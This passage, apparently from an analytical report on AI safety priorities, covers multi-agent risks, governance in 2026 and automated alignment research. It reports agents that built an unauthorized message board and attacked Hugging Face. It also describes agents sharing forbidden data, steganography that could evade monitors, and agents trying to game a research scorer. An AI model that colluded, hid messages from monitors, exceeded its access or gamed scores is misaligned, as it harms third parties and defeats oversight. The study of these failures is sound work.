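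An experiment by Anthropic complicates this. Its researchers had 45 agents look for security flaws in software, gave them a forum for exchanging information, and compared them with agents working independently. According to the Foundation, the two groups found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computing. The Foundation expects coordination to help more in real attacks. That is plausible in the Hugging Face case, where the agents had to complete a chain of steps and different agents did different steps, whereas a search for flaws divides easily into separate jobs.

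The most reasonable reading is that training made the models willing to attack and the board spread the means to do it. OpenAI attributes the attack to impossible tasks, persistence, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goals. The attack might not have happened if any one of these had been missing, so their contributions overlap, and it is hard to say what share was a group effect.

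This reading supports improving the alignment of individual systems, up to a point. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the software and instructions that surround its commercial products reduced its models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. A reduction of that size among the 533 agents would leave about five willing to attack. Those five might still have been dangerous, because a single agent found both the working credentials and the first technique for extracting data from Hugging Face. A group that shares everything needs only a few willing members to make a discovery, but it needs more of them to exploit it.

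Groups don't always make their members worse. One agent considered emailing a researcher to get access to a private dataset, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the board to approve or veto it, which an agent working alone could not have done. METR reports that ethical constraints stopped the agents from going ahead.

### An experiment that would separate them

The attack and team experiments don't settle whether single-system tests miss group failures, because a single-system test can be much better than the usual one. For example, a researcher could put one agent in a simulated workplace with scripted colleagues who propose an attack. If the agent goes along, the researcher has found the fault without testing a real group. Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams with a single agent that did the whole job, so their results don't show how well testing one agent in a team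 member's role would have predicted the team's behavior.

A better experiment would put each model through four arrangements in a sealed environment.

| Arrangement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task | How the model behaves in an ordinary test |
| One agent does the whole task with as much computing as a team | Whether the team behaves differently only because it does more work |
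| One agent plays a team member among scripted colleagues | Whether the model follows bad suggestions or ignores harm outside its own job |
| Several real agents work together | What the group actually does |

The researchers would use the single-agent results to forecast how often each group would cause harm, and publish the forecasts before running any groups. They would need models from several developers, and groups that mix models and owners, because nearly all the evidence so far comes from copies working toward the same goal. If the forecasts held up, better single-system tests would be enough. If models that passed every single-agent arrangement still caused harm together, the single-agent tests would have missed a group failure.

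Thirty test runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs, and testing for a very rare but catastrophic failure would take far more. All the agents on one message board count as a single run because they influence each other. Large groups are therefore expensive to test, and researchers may have to rely on small groups and on simulations whose accuracy they would have to check.

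OpenAI could run a narrower version by repeating the July tests in a sealed copy of the environment, with and without a way for agents to communicate. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the main model involved. Studying how the behavior had arisen in training was also outside METR's remit.

### What the research could offer, and to whom

Tests are the least controversial product of multi-agent research. The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks current evaluations are bad at measuring what groups of agents can do or tend to do. Hammond and colleagues want developers to test models alongside other agents for cooperation, bias and vulnerability, and to check whether simulations match real use. If regulators or customers adopted such tests, they could ask developers for evidence about groups of agents as well as single systems.

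Shared norms of conduct could prevent clashes like the one between the three Claude agents. For example, agents might ask a person before overriding another agent's work, or consider whether an unexplained change was a mistake before treating it as sabotage. But a developer can train such norms only into its own models. Companies would have to agree on norms that protect agents with different owners from each other, so this research soon leads to standards and governance.

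Infrastructure means the identities, records and channels through which agents deal with each other. The agents in July built much of this themselves within days, without needing a research program to teach them. Their work included mailboxes, rules for placing a hold or veto on an action, and signatures that let other agents check who had sent a message. They had no reason to build the parts that would serve people, such as a link from each agent to an owner who is answerable for it, or records that an investigator can read and no agent can alter.

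Detecting collusion may be the hardest of these tasks. In July, the agents mostly wrote in abbreviated but readable English. Hammond and colleagues also worry about steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text), which would defeat a monitor that only reads what agents write to each other. The two pricing programs send no messages. To catch them, a competition authority would have to compare their prices with those competition would produce. It would also need the power to act without proof of an agreement, which competition law usually requires.

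The July attack is some evidence for Critch's warning that training agents to cooperate with each other could shut people out. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of improvising communication channels began as a side effect of training them with an official tool for working together, where cooperation was useful. During one training run, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed about level, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Some agents described their sacrifices for each other as altruistic, even though the attack harmed Hugging Face.

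Companies will fund training in teamwork anyway, because they can sell teams of AI agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that in Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a group of Claude agents scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent while using 3.75 times as much computing. This result fits Critch's forecast that multi-agent learning would not stay neglected. An outside donor who funds better teamwork among AI agents is therefore paying for something that companies already want and that carries a risk.

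The warning doesn't apply equally to everything called cooperation. Agents that can't cooperate also do damage, as the three in the shared software project did. Trivedi and his co-authors define cooperation as the way a whole society, people included, settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. By that definition, the pricing programs aren't cooperating. Even the branch of research that worried Critch, in which agents are trained separately with competing goals, can be used safely. He thought real institutions' systems would probably interact under those conditions, so researchers can use it to find failures without deploying the agents.

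A donor could judge a project by asking whether its results would still be useful if agents tried to work together against people's wishes. A test for unsanctioned cooperation would still be useful, and so would a record that agents can't change, but a training method that makes agents trust each other more might make matters worse. Carl Shulman doubts that people need to do such research before capable AI can help with it. His doubt applies more to bargaining theory than to these tests, since companies are already deploying groups of agents.

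This kind of research also depends on someone acting on its results. On June 27, almost two weeks before the attack began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service failed a week later. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, wiped the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents set up a new board the next day. A better detector might have made the warning clearer, but someone with the authority to stop the tests would still have had to decide that agents talking to each other was a good enough reason.

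## Whether extra effort can change governance and coordination

A rule that told OpenAI's staff when to stop a test would have to come from the company, a legislature or an agreement among rivals. The structural view favors putting more people and money into getting such rules made and enforced. Whether that is good advice depends on how much progress extra effort would bring and how many people are already trying.

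### Proposals without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they think people can still intervene. They group the options into measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning society as a whole.

Measurement is the easiest work to start. Government statisticians could report AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labor and capital. Researchers could track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still produce. They could also track how complicated new laws become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them. Most of this needs nobody's permission. But Kulveit and colleagues list where the tipping points lie as an open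 question, so nobody yet knows what level of any measure should cause alarm.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits such as laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue that would help pay for human participation in important sectors. Each limit gives up something valuable, and the more it gives up, the more a company gains by evading it. A bank may obey a rule that costs it 1 percent of its profits but hire lawyers to get around one that costs 30 percent. A country that adopts strict limits on its own may also fall behind economically, leaving the strongest economies in the places where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

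To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They also want people to be able to understand the work that AI systems do in law and science. They warn that making institutions easier for people to steer may not be enough, since a direct democracy, for instance, would be more exposed to a culture that had already drifted away from human interests.

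The last category, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", is more a research question than a proposal. The question is how a whole society of people and machines could keep serving people, and they say the field lacks a convincing picture of what success would look like.

Other researchers have since worked on single items from this list. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with an AI assistant, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* addressed taxation, and Ryan Greenblatt's personal AI representatives are a version of the delegates. Governments have begun to include related subjects in their research agendas. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on societal resilience that includes infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, and a companion report lists multi-agent stability among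 its principles for managing agents. The items still don't form a plan. A tax on AI use in one country, for example, has the same problem as any limit that other countries refuse to adopt.

80,000 Hours does not score the scale, neglectedness or solvability of gradual disempowerment in its profile of the problem. It is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and it finds the best interventions unclear. One argument it lists against working on the problem is that there may be no good solutions. It guesses that most people can help best through research, and it wants historians, economists and political scientists as well as machine-learning specialists. It expects governance careers to become more important once researchers understand the threat better. A donor who funds this problem today is therefore mostly paying for knowledge, which will be useful only if someone still has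 time to act on it.

### Counting people

The most detailed count of people working on AI safety dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organizations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated from their websites how many full-time staff worked on safety. The estimate was 620 people in technical work and 489 in non-technical work, including policy research, advocacy and forecasting, up from the same person's 2022 estimates of about 300 and 100. Non-technical work therefore seems to have grown fivefold while technical work doubled, though some of the growth probably comes from a more complete list.

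The 489 include 85 people at the European Union's AI Office and the British and American government institutes. Only 79 worked for organizations the compiler classed as advocacy groups. On the technical side, the compiler labeled just two groups as working on multi-agent alignment, with 11 people between them. The list has no category for gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours names the Alignment of Complex Systems group, Forethought and Rethink Priorities as places to study it. Those three had 18 people in the count, many of whom probably work on other things.

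The table puts the head count on the 80,000 Hours scale, where a factor of ten is worth two points.

| Kind of work | People counted in 2025 | How many times larger technical work is | Points for neglectedness, relative to technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical safety | 620 | 1 | 0 |
| All non-technical safety | 489 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Advocacy groups only | 79 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Three groups that could study gradual disempowerment | 18 at most | 34 | 3.1 |
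| Groups labeled multi-agent alignment | 11 | 56 | 3.5 |

Neglect gives almost no advantage to governance as a whole, but it gives a large one to multi-agent research and the study of gradual disempowerment. That advantage is bigger than the 1.9 points that an 82 percent share of the risk added in the two-step model.

These figures are uncertain. A researcher at one university center commented that the list counted 10 people there when there were about 18. Someone at another institute, listed with 25 people, thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Errors of that size change a score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, which is more than the gap between governance and technical work.

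The definition of technical safety staff matters even more. The list credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with 85 such staff. The columnist Parmy Olson similarly estimated in March 2026 that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Neither estimate includes everyone who trains products to follow instructions. Adding 3,000 such people to the technical side would give governance a lead of 1.7 points. The multi-agent figure is almost certainly too low, since the list omits the Cooperative AI Foundation and most university researchers. If the true number were 100, multi-agent work's advantage would shrink from 3.5 points to 1.6.

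New people are more concentrated in technical work than the current workforce is. Estimates from spring 2026 suggest that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships that year, and perhaps several hundred would finish policy fellowships. At least a few policy programs accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because they couldn't find enough qualified applicants. Employers seem to want people who understand both the technology and the policy process, and people with long experience in politics. Many of the jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship. A technical graduate who switches to governance because the field looks small may not qualify for the jobs it needs to fill.

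### Counting money

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers last updated around August 2026, has figures for both years for nine funders, which total about $540 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money would come from Coefficient Giving. Many of the numbers are guesses. For example, the compiler estimated Longview Philanthropy's figure by doubling the growth in its reported total over the first half of the year. The totals also count some money twice because funders give through each other.

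The bulletin describes what some funders want, though it doesn't separate technical work from governance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, favors data-center certification, speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, as well as healthcare technology, the business Critch entered. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic, which planned to give away $100 million in 2026, lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its interests.

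Older grants are easier to divide between governance and technical safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which draws on a database of 323 events up to June 2026, puts governance grants at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. A single gift can distort these totals. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, about three times the governance total for 2023. Since about 2023 governments have also spent more than philanthropists, including about $159 million from Britain for its AI institute and related research.

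Judging by the number of people and the amount of money in the field, the general case for more governance funding seems much weaker than it was in 2018. With budgets growing more than threefold in a year, the main shortage is probably of people who can spend the money well. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, expected to give $250 million with a grantmaking staff of two. A foundation that pays for a new group to study markets full of AI agents may double the size of that field, whereas another million dollars for an established policy institute would go to work that many others already fund.

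### What coordination achieved in 2026

Extra work in a neglected field may still be futile. The best evidence on whether it can improve governance and coordination is what companies and governments did in 2026, when competition was intense and several systems had visibly failed.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to have in place as its models become more powerful. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge was voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, but it allows them to publish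 a weaker one. The new condition fits the structural view, since a promise to hold back alone is harder to keep when rivals are close. It also weakens the case for trying to make AI safer by persuading one company at a time.

Pressure in the other direction grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI reported in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.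 Companies made firm promises about evaluators, which each can accept by itself, but offered at most expressions of support for coordinating the pace of progress. The largest changes in conduct that month were OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, both made after failures in its own systems.

On September 29, six companies signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

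The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, and a company that misses one will be expected to explain why, though it will not have broken a law.

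The United States and China agreed in late September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 10 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance it. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such agreements require, among other things, a common definition of the problem and monitoring. Shared testing methods could help with the definition and eventually with monitoring, but the two governments had announced no limits to monitor. An incident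 channel might still prevent a crisis like Critch's flash war, in which one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack.

The European Union has gone furthest with binding rules. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments that lawmakers agreed in 2026 left these duties unchanged. But they postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses, by more than a year in some cases, which shows that even binding law can be weakened under pressure.

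| Event | Can anyone enforce it? | Change in conduct by early December | Likely outside contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy | No | The company has fewer reasons to pause | None toward restraint |
| Promises to admit evaluators | No | Two companies promised access | Earlier work by independent testers |
| White House accord | No | Six companies accepted dates for audits and controls | Research on audits, but incidents probably mattered more |
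| US–China dialogue | No | Agreement on talks and a warning channel | Possibly research on testing models |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Developers have to document and assess their models | Independent experts drafted the code of practice |

### Who can claim credit

The European code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, is the clearest case of outside influence. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Someone had to decide what counted as an adequate risk assessment, and people who had studied the question were available to do it.

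The American case is less certain. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes research on how independent reviewers could check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. GovAI, a policy institute with about 40 people in 2025, was doing this work well before the White House asked for external auditors. It may have influenced that request, but the order of events doesn't prove it, because audits are an obvious idea and companies already have their accounts audited. Outside researchers are more likely to have influenced the accord's terms than its timing, which the attack on Hugging Face probably explains.

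State law is a better test because advocates there publicly sponsor bills. Encode, a group with about seven people in the 2025 count, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and an off-switch for the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Encode and others returned the next year with SB 53, which focuses on transparency, and Newsom signed it. A small group can evidently help pass a law, though this one was much weaker than the one Encode first wanted.

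### Reasons to expect little

The veto supports one of the main doubts about governance work, that large political forces overwhelm small efforts. In January 2025 a new American administration repealed its predecessor's executive order on AI and turned federal policy toward American dominance in the field. Years of careful policy work could do little to prevent this after the election. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. They also found a strong bias toward the status quo, which makes new laws harder to pass. For AI, the organized interests include some of the richest companies in the world.

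Rules that do pass may make things worse. One commenter on Critch's 2020 post distrusted any claim that a regulator speaks for the public. The commenter argued that a board keeps a company in line with one group of people and a regulator with another, so the details of the arrangement matter more than how many people are supposedly represented. Rules can also backfire, and in Jensen and colleagues' race model, expensive chips or a modest subsidy to one company sometimes do. A campaigner who doesn't know whether a rule would help or backfire could do harm by getting it passed.

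In the same discussion, Paul Christiano doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve institutions directly. He considered that work one of the most important things anyone could do for the world, but he did not expect it to look like AI research. He also favored making AI better at the tasks that help a society guide itself. On this view, someone who accepts the whole structural argument can still advise a machine-learning graduate to keep working on machine learning.

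Another participant thought Christiano had decided too early, because experiments with learning agents might reveal that future AI systems tend to coordinate in some harmful way that a particular new regulation could prevent. Until someone runs them, the participant argued, nobody can know whether AI needs different institutional reforms from everything else. The July attack strengthens this argument, because agents built a shared message board and a veto system within days, and a lawmaker who had never heard of such behavior would not have thought to write a rule about it. This justifies paying technical researchers to find out which rules are needed, but it doesn't show that they would be good at getting those rules passed.

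### When a window opens

The best answer to the argument about large political forces is that their direction changes over time. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period when the public recognizes a problem, politicians want to act, and a workable proposal is ready. The US Congress created a public board to inspect company auditors less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 amid an accounting scandal. People who want a rule usually can't bring about the first two conditions, but they can have a proposal ready.

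The two-step model gives a rough estimate of the value of preparing for new AI rules. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a window for serious rules opens in the next few years. Suppose also that a good rule passes in 10 percent of such windows if nobody prepares and in 30 percent if a team does, and that the rule raises the chance that coordination succeeds from 50 to 60 percent. If alignment has a 90 percent chance of success, the team's work adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0054 to the chance of a good outcome. This is about the same as the 0.005 added by cutting the chance of alignment failure by a tenth.

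| Assumption | Gain from preparing |
|---|---|
| 30 percent chance of a window | 0.0054 |
| The window is already open | 0.018 |
| 30 percent chance, but preparing also adds a 5-point chance of a rule that does equal harm | 0.0041 |
| 30 percent chance, and the rule improves coordination by only 2 points | 0.0011 |

All of these inputs are invented, and the last row shows how much the results depend on them. If a window allows only rules as weak as a voluntary accord, preparation is worth far less than alignment research. If a window is already open, preparation is worth more than three times as much, although by then it may be too late to start from nothing.

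Some governance work looks unusually tractable in 2026 because the people in power have already asked for it and need somebody to work out the details. Six companies and the White House want auditors, two rival governments want to compare testing methods, and the European Commission can fine developers who don't comply. None of them can get far without a clear idea of what a good test is. This helps much less with limiting the speed of development, which the White House has not asked for. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

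Auditors are already in short supply. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known independent testers of AI models, had 50 people between them in the 2025 count. METR's two investigators spent six days on the July attack alone, without access to the main model involved. Six companies have now promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. They may turn to accounting firms, which have plenty of staff but little experience of reading an agent's records. Anyone who specifies in the next few months what an auditor must be allowed to see, and trains people to examine it, could influence how these audits work for years.

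## Whether coordination work can be left to AI systems

Time spent training as an auditor could go to alignment research instead. Some people who take competition seriously think much of the coordination work can wait, because AI systems will be able to do it once people can trust them. They think people should solve single-system alignment now and let aligned systems work out how to cooperate later.

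### Kosoy's shortcut

Vanessa Kosoy made this argument in 2021, in the discussion under Critch's story of the production web. Kosoy first reconstructed the case for cooperation research. On this view, every safety method reduces capability somewhat, so systems that can't make deals will become less safe as they compete, while systems that can will agree to stay safe. Companies will also want systems that can make deals, because deals are profitable. Kosoy thought that case had merit, but pointed out that a company with an aligned but uncooperative AI could ask it to design a cooperative one. The uncooperative AI would even have a reason to change itself, if it thought there was a small chance that its rivals would do the same. Kosoy therefore found it plausible that solving single-system alignment would solve cooperation too, but wanted more research on the question.

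The prisoner's dilemma between two companies, with the same payoffs as before (3 each for holding back, 1 each for racing, 5 and 0 if only one races), shows when this works. Suppose an agent can convert to a rule of holding back only with other converts, and converts always recognize each other. If they never mistake a racer for a convert, converting never lowers the agent's payoff and raises it by 2 when the rival has also converted, so Kosoy is right that a tiny chance of meeting a convert is enough. If they make that mistake 10 percent of the time, converting raises the expected payoff only when the chance that the rival is a convert is above about 6 percent. That threshold rises to 20 percent if they make the mistake 25 percent of the time, and if they make it half the time, converting never helps.

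The shortcut therefore depends on agents being able to inspect each other well, which is a reason for people to work on interpretability now. It also depends on the agents' owners, such as a board or a government, because a loyal AI shouldn't rewrite its own goals without their permission.

Carl Shulman doubted that technical work on multi-agent learning was particularly helpful, because aligned systems could do it themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems came earlier, among the humans developing AI. A donor who agrees with him has a reason to spend less on multi-agent theory, but not less on governance.

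Another participant asked why the automated chief executives in Critch's story wouldn't warn their boards and broker a deal with the other companies. They might, but antitrust law could still forbid the deal, and only people can change that law.

### What happens in the meantime

Weaker AI systems may do lasting damage before anyone builds one that could design safe cooperation. In Jesse Clifton's flash war scenario, AI systems that are weak strategists commit to instant retaliation. A wiser system that arrived a year later would inherit those commitments, and withdrawing them might look like weakness to the other side. By then, citizens may also have too little influence left to make their government adopt an AI's plan for restoring it.

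Leaders may also trust AI in a field where it is weak, as Clifton feared. One participant in the discussion expected bargaining skill to rise with general ability, at least in systems that do what their owners would approve of after careful thought. The experiments with teams of Claude agents showed no clear trend of that kind. Critch's 2020 objection that people can't check an AI's answer to a question they have never studied also applies.

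Even a good proposal has to pass through slow institutions. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. An AI system might have drafted the text in an afternoon, but governments and companies would still have argued over it.

Treaties face a further delay because methods of verifying them have to be developed first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that rival states will struggle to sustain an agreement on AI if they cannot verify each other's compliance. It recommends that a US Department of Energy national laboratory start developing verification methods, including on-site inspections, remote sensing, and chips that can report how their owners use them. AI might shorten the research, but factories would still have to make the chips and rival governments would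 have to accept them. A government that waits for an AI to propose a treaty may therefore have no way to check whether its rivals are complying.

### Machines that help people agree

AI can also help people reach their own agreements, which requires much less trust than letting it make agreements for them. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which collects people's written opinions, drafts a statement the group might endorse, and revises it based on their criticism. According to the review *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system outperformed human mediators at finding common ground, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, its revised statements tended to give minority views too much weight.

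*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which people in a dispute had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the human mediators at reducing negative emotion. It also suggested more trade-offs, in which each side gives up something it cares less about. The evidence that this led to better deals was only marginally significant. An experienced human mediator would also be a harder comparison.

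*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind, with less encouraging results. The test put 879 people into groups of three for discussions of up to five minutes about how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, even in the second study, which had 225 groups and was designed to detect small effects. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was about as unequal as before.

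The facilitators also changed some decisions, moving some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under these same conditions. This is a small version of Clifton's worry. A bias of a few points matters little in one conversation about charity, but a popular mediator could push thousands of negotiations in the same direction without the negotiators noticing.

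*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) proposes a more limited role for AI. Its system prepares people before they meet and writes a report for a human mediator, because there are far too few mediators to meet demand. The two studies that tested it used a conflict between roommates.

Using AI mediators may not save much time because, as *Habermolt* (2026) observes, participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. If 100 people each spend three hours on a question and a human mediator spends ten, replacing the mediator saves 10 hours out of 310, or about 3 percent. Letting AI representatives deliberate for the participants would save far more time, but the participants would then be delegating the decision again.

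These experiments are encouraging about ordinary disputes, but they provide little evidence about a race between companies or states. The parties to a race may understand each other perfectly and still expect to be cheated, and if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a calmer conversation doesn't change the payoffs.

### Alignment research without the researchers

If AI can take over alignment research sooner than coordination, the delegation argument instead supports leaving alignment to AI and having people work on governance. The strongest evidence that AI can take over alignment first comes from an August 2026 study at Anthropic.

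In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The agents shared their results in a forum.

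Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, using three to five public tests for each fault. They combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

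According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap on all ten faults. The top-ranked method for each fault beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans got only one attempt and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat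 this as a direct comparison.

In the deception results, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on the comparison. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human researchers averaged 20 percent. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents the human ideas as starting points, and the result may be more telling for a funder. In 30 such runs, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction, so human guidance seems to have added little for these faults. It is also expensive. Eight hours from one researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200, while five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computing power for training models.

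Chen and colleagues also used a weaker model to align a stronger one, which is closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the gap on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only those ten faults. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

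A monitor found the agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts led to a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### The part that is hard to check

All ten faults already had tests, but alignment researchers worry most about faults that don't. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments of whether a new system is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

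Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. One is deciding how much a laboratory test shows about a powerful system in the world. Another is combining many studies that may share the same mistake. If five studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling a system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If one shared assumption causes all the errors, the chance is 10 percent.

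Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Copies of one model also share blind spots. Later experiments can correct a wrong theory in physics, but if developers release a dangerous system because a safety assessment was wrong, they might have no chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers have to train AI to do these tasks reliably the first time, and say that the leading ideas for doing so face unsolved problems.

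Kosoy's shortcut has the same problem. It is also hard to judge in advance whether a plan for cooperation between rival AI systems will hold in a crisis, and a failure could be just as irreversible. Someone who doubts that AI can be left to certify its successors has a similar reason to doubt that it can be left to design such a plan.

### When a researcher should switch

Partial automation can make an alignment researcher more valuable. Suppose an alignment project takes eight weeks of experiments and two weeks of deciding what to test and what the results mean, while a governance project takes two weeks of drafting and eight weeks of persuading and negotiating. Suppose also that a governance project is worth three times as much as an alignment project. If AI learns to do the experiments and the drafting without taking any of a person's time, that person could finish five alignment projects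 in ten weeks but only 1.25 governance projects, which would be worth 3.75 alignment projects.

| What AI does | Value of ten weeks on alignment | Value of ten weeks on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 |
| Experiments and drafting | 5 | 3.75 |
| Experiments and drafting, but each alignment project is now worth half as much | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| All alignment work, and drafting | 0 | 3.75 |

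The best choice shifts from governance to alignment and then back to governance as automation advances. The shift to alignment may never happen if the early projects solve the most important problems.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the bottom row may be close for faults with good public tests. Most other alignment work seems nearer the second row. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model supervising it. But they also wrote that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

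OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar halfway stage across the company's research. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday, though how long agents run may differ greatly from how much they achieve. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people set the priorities.

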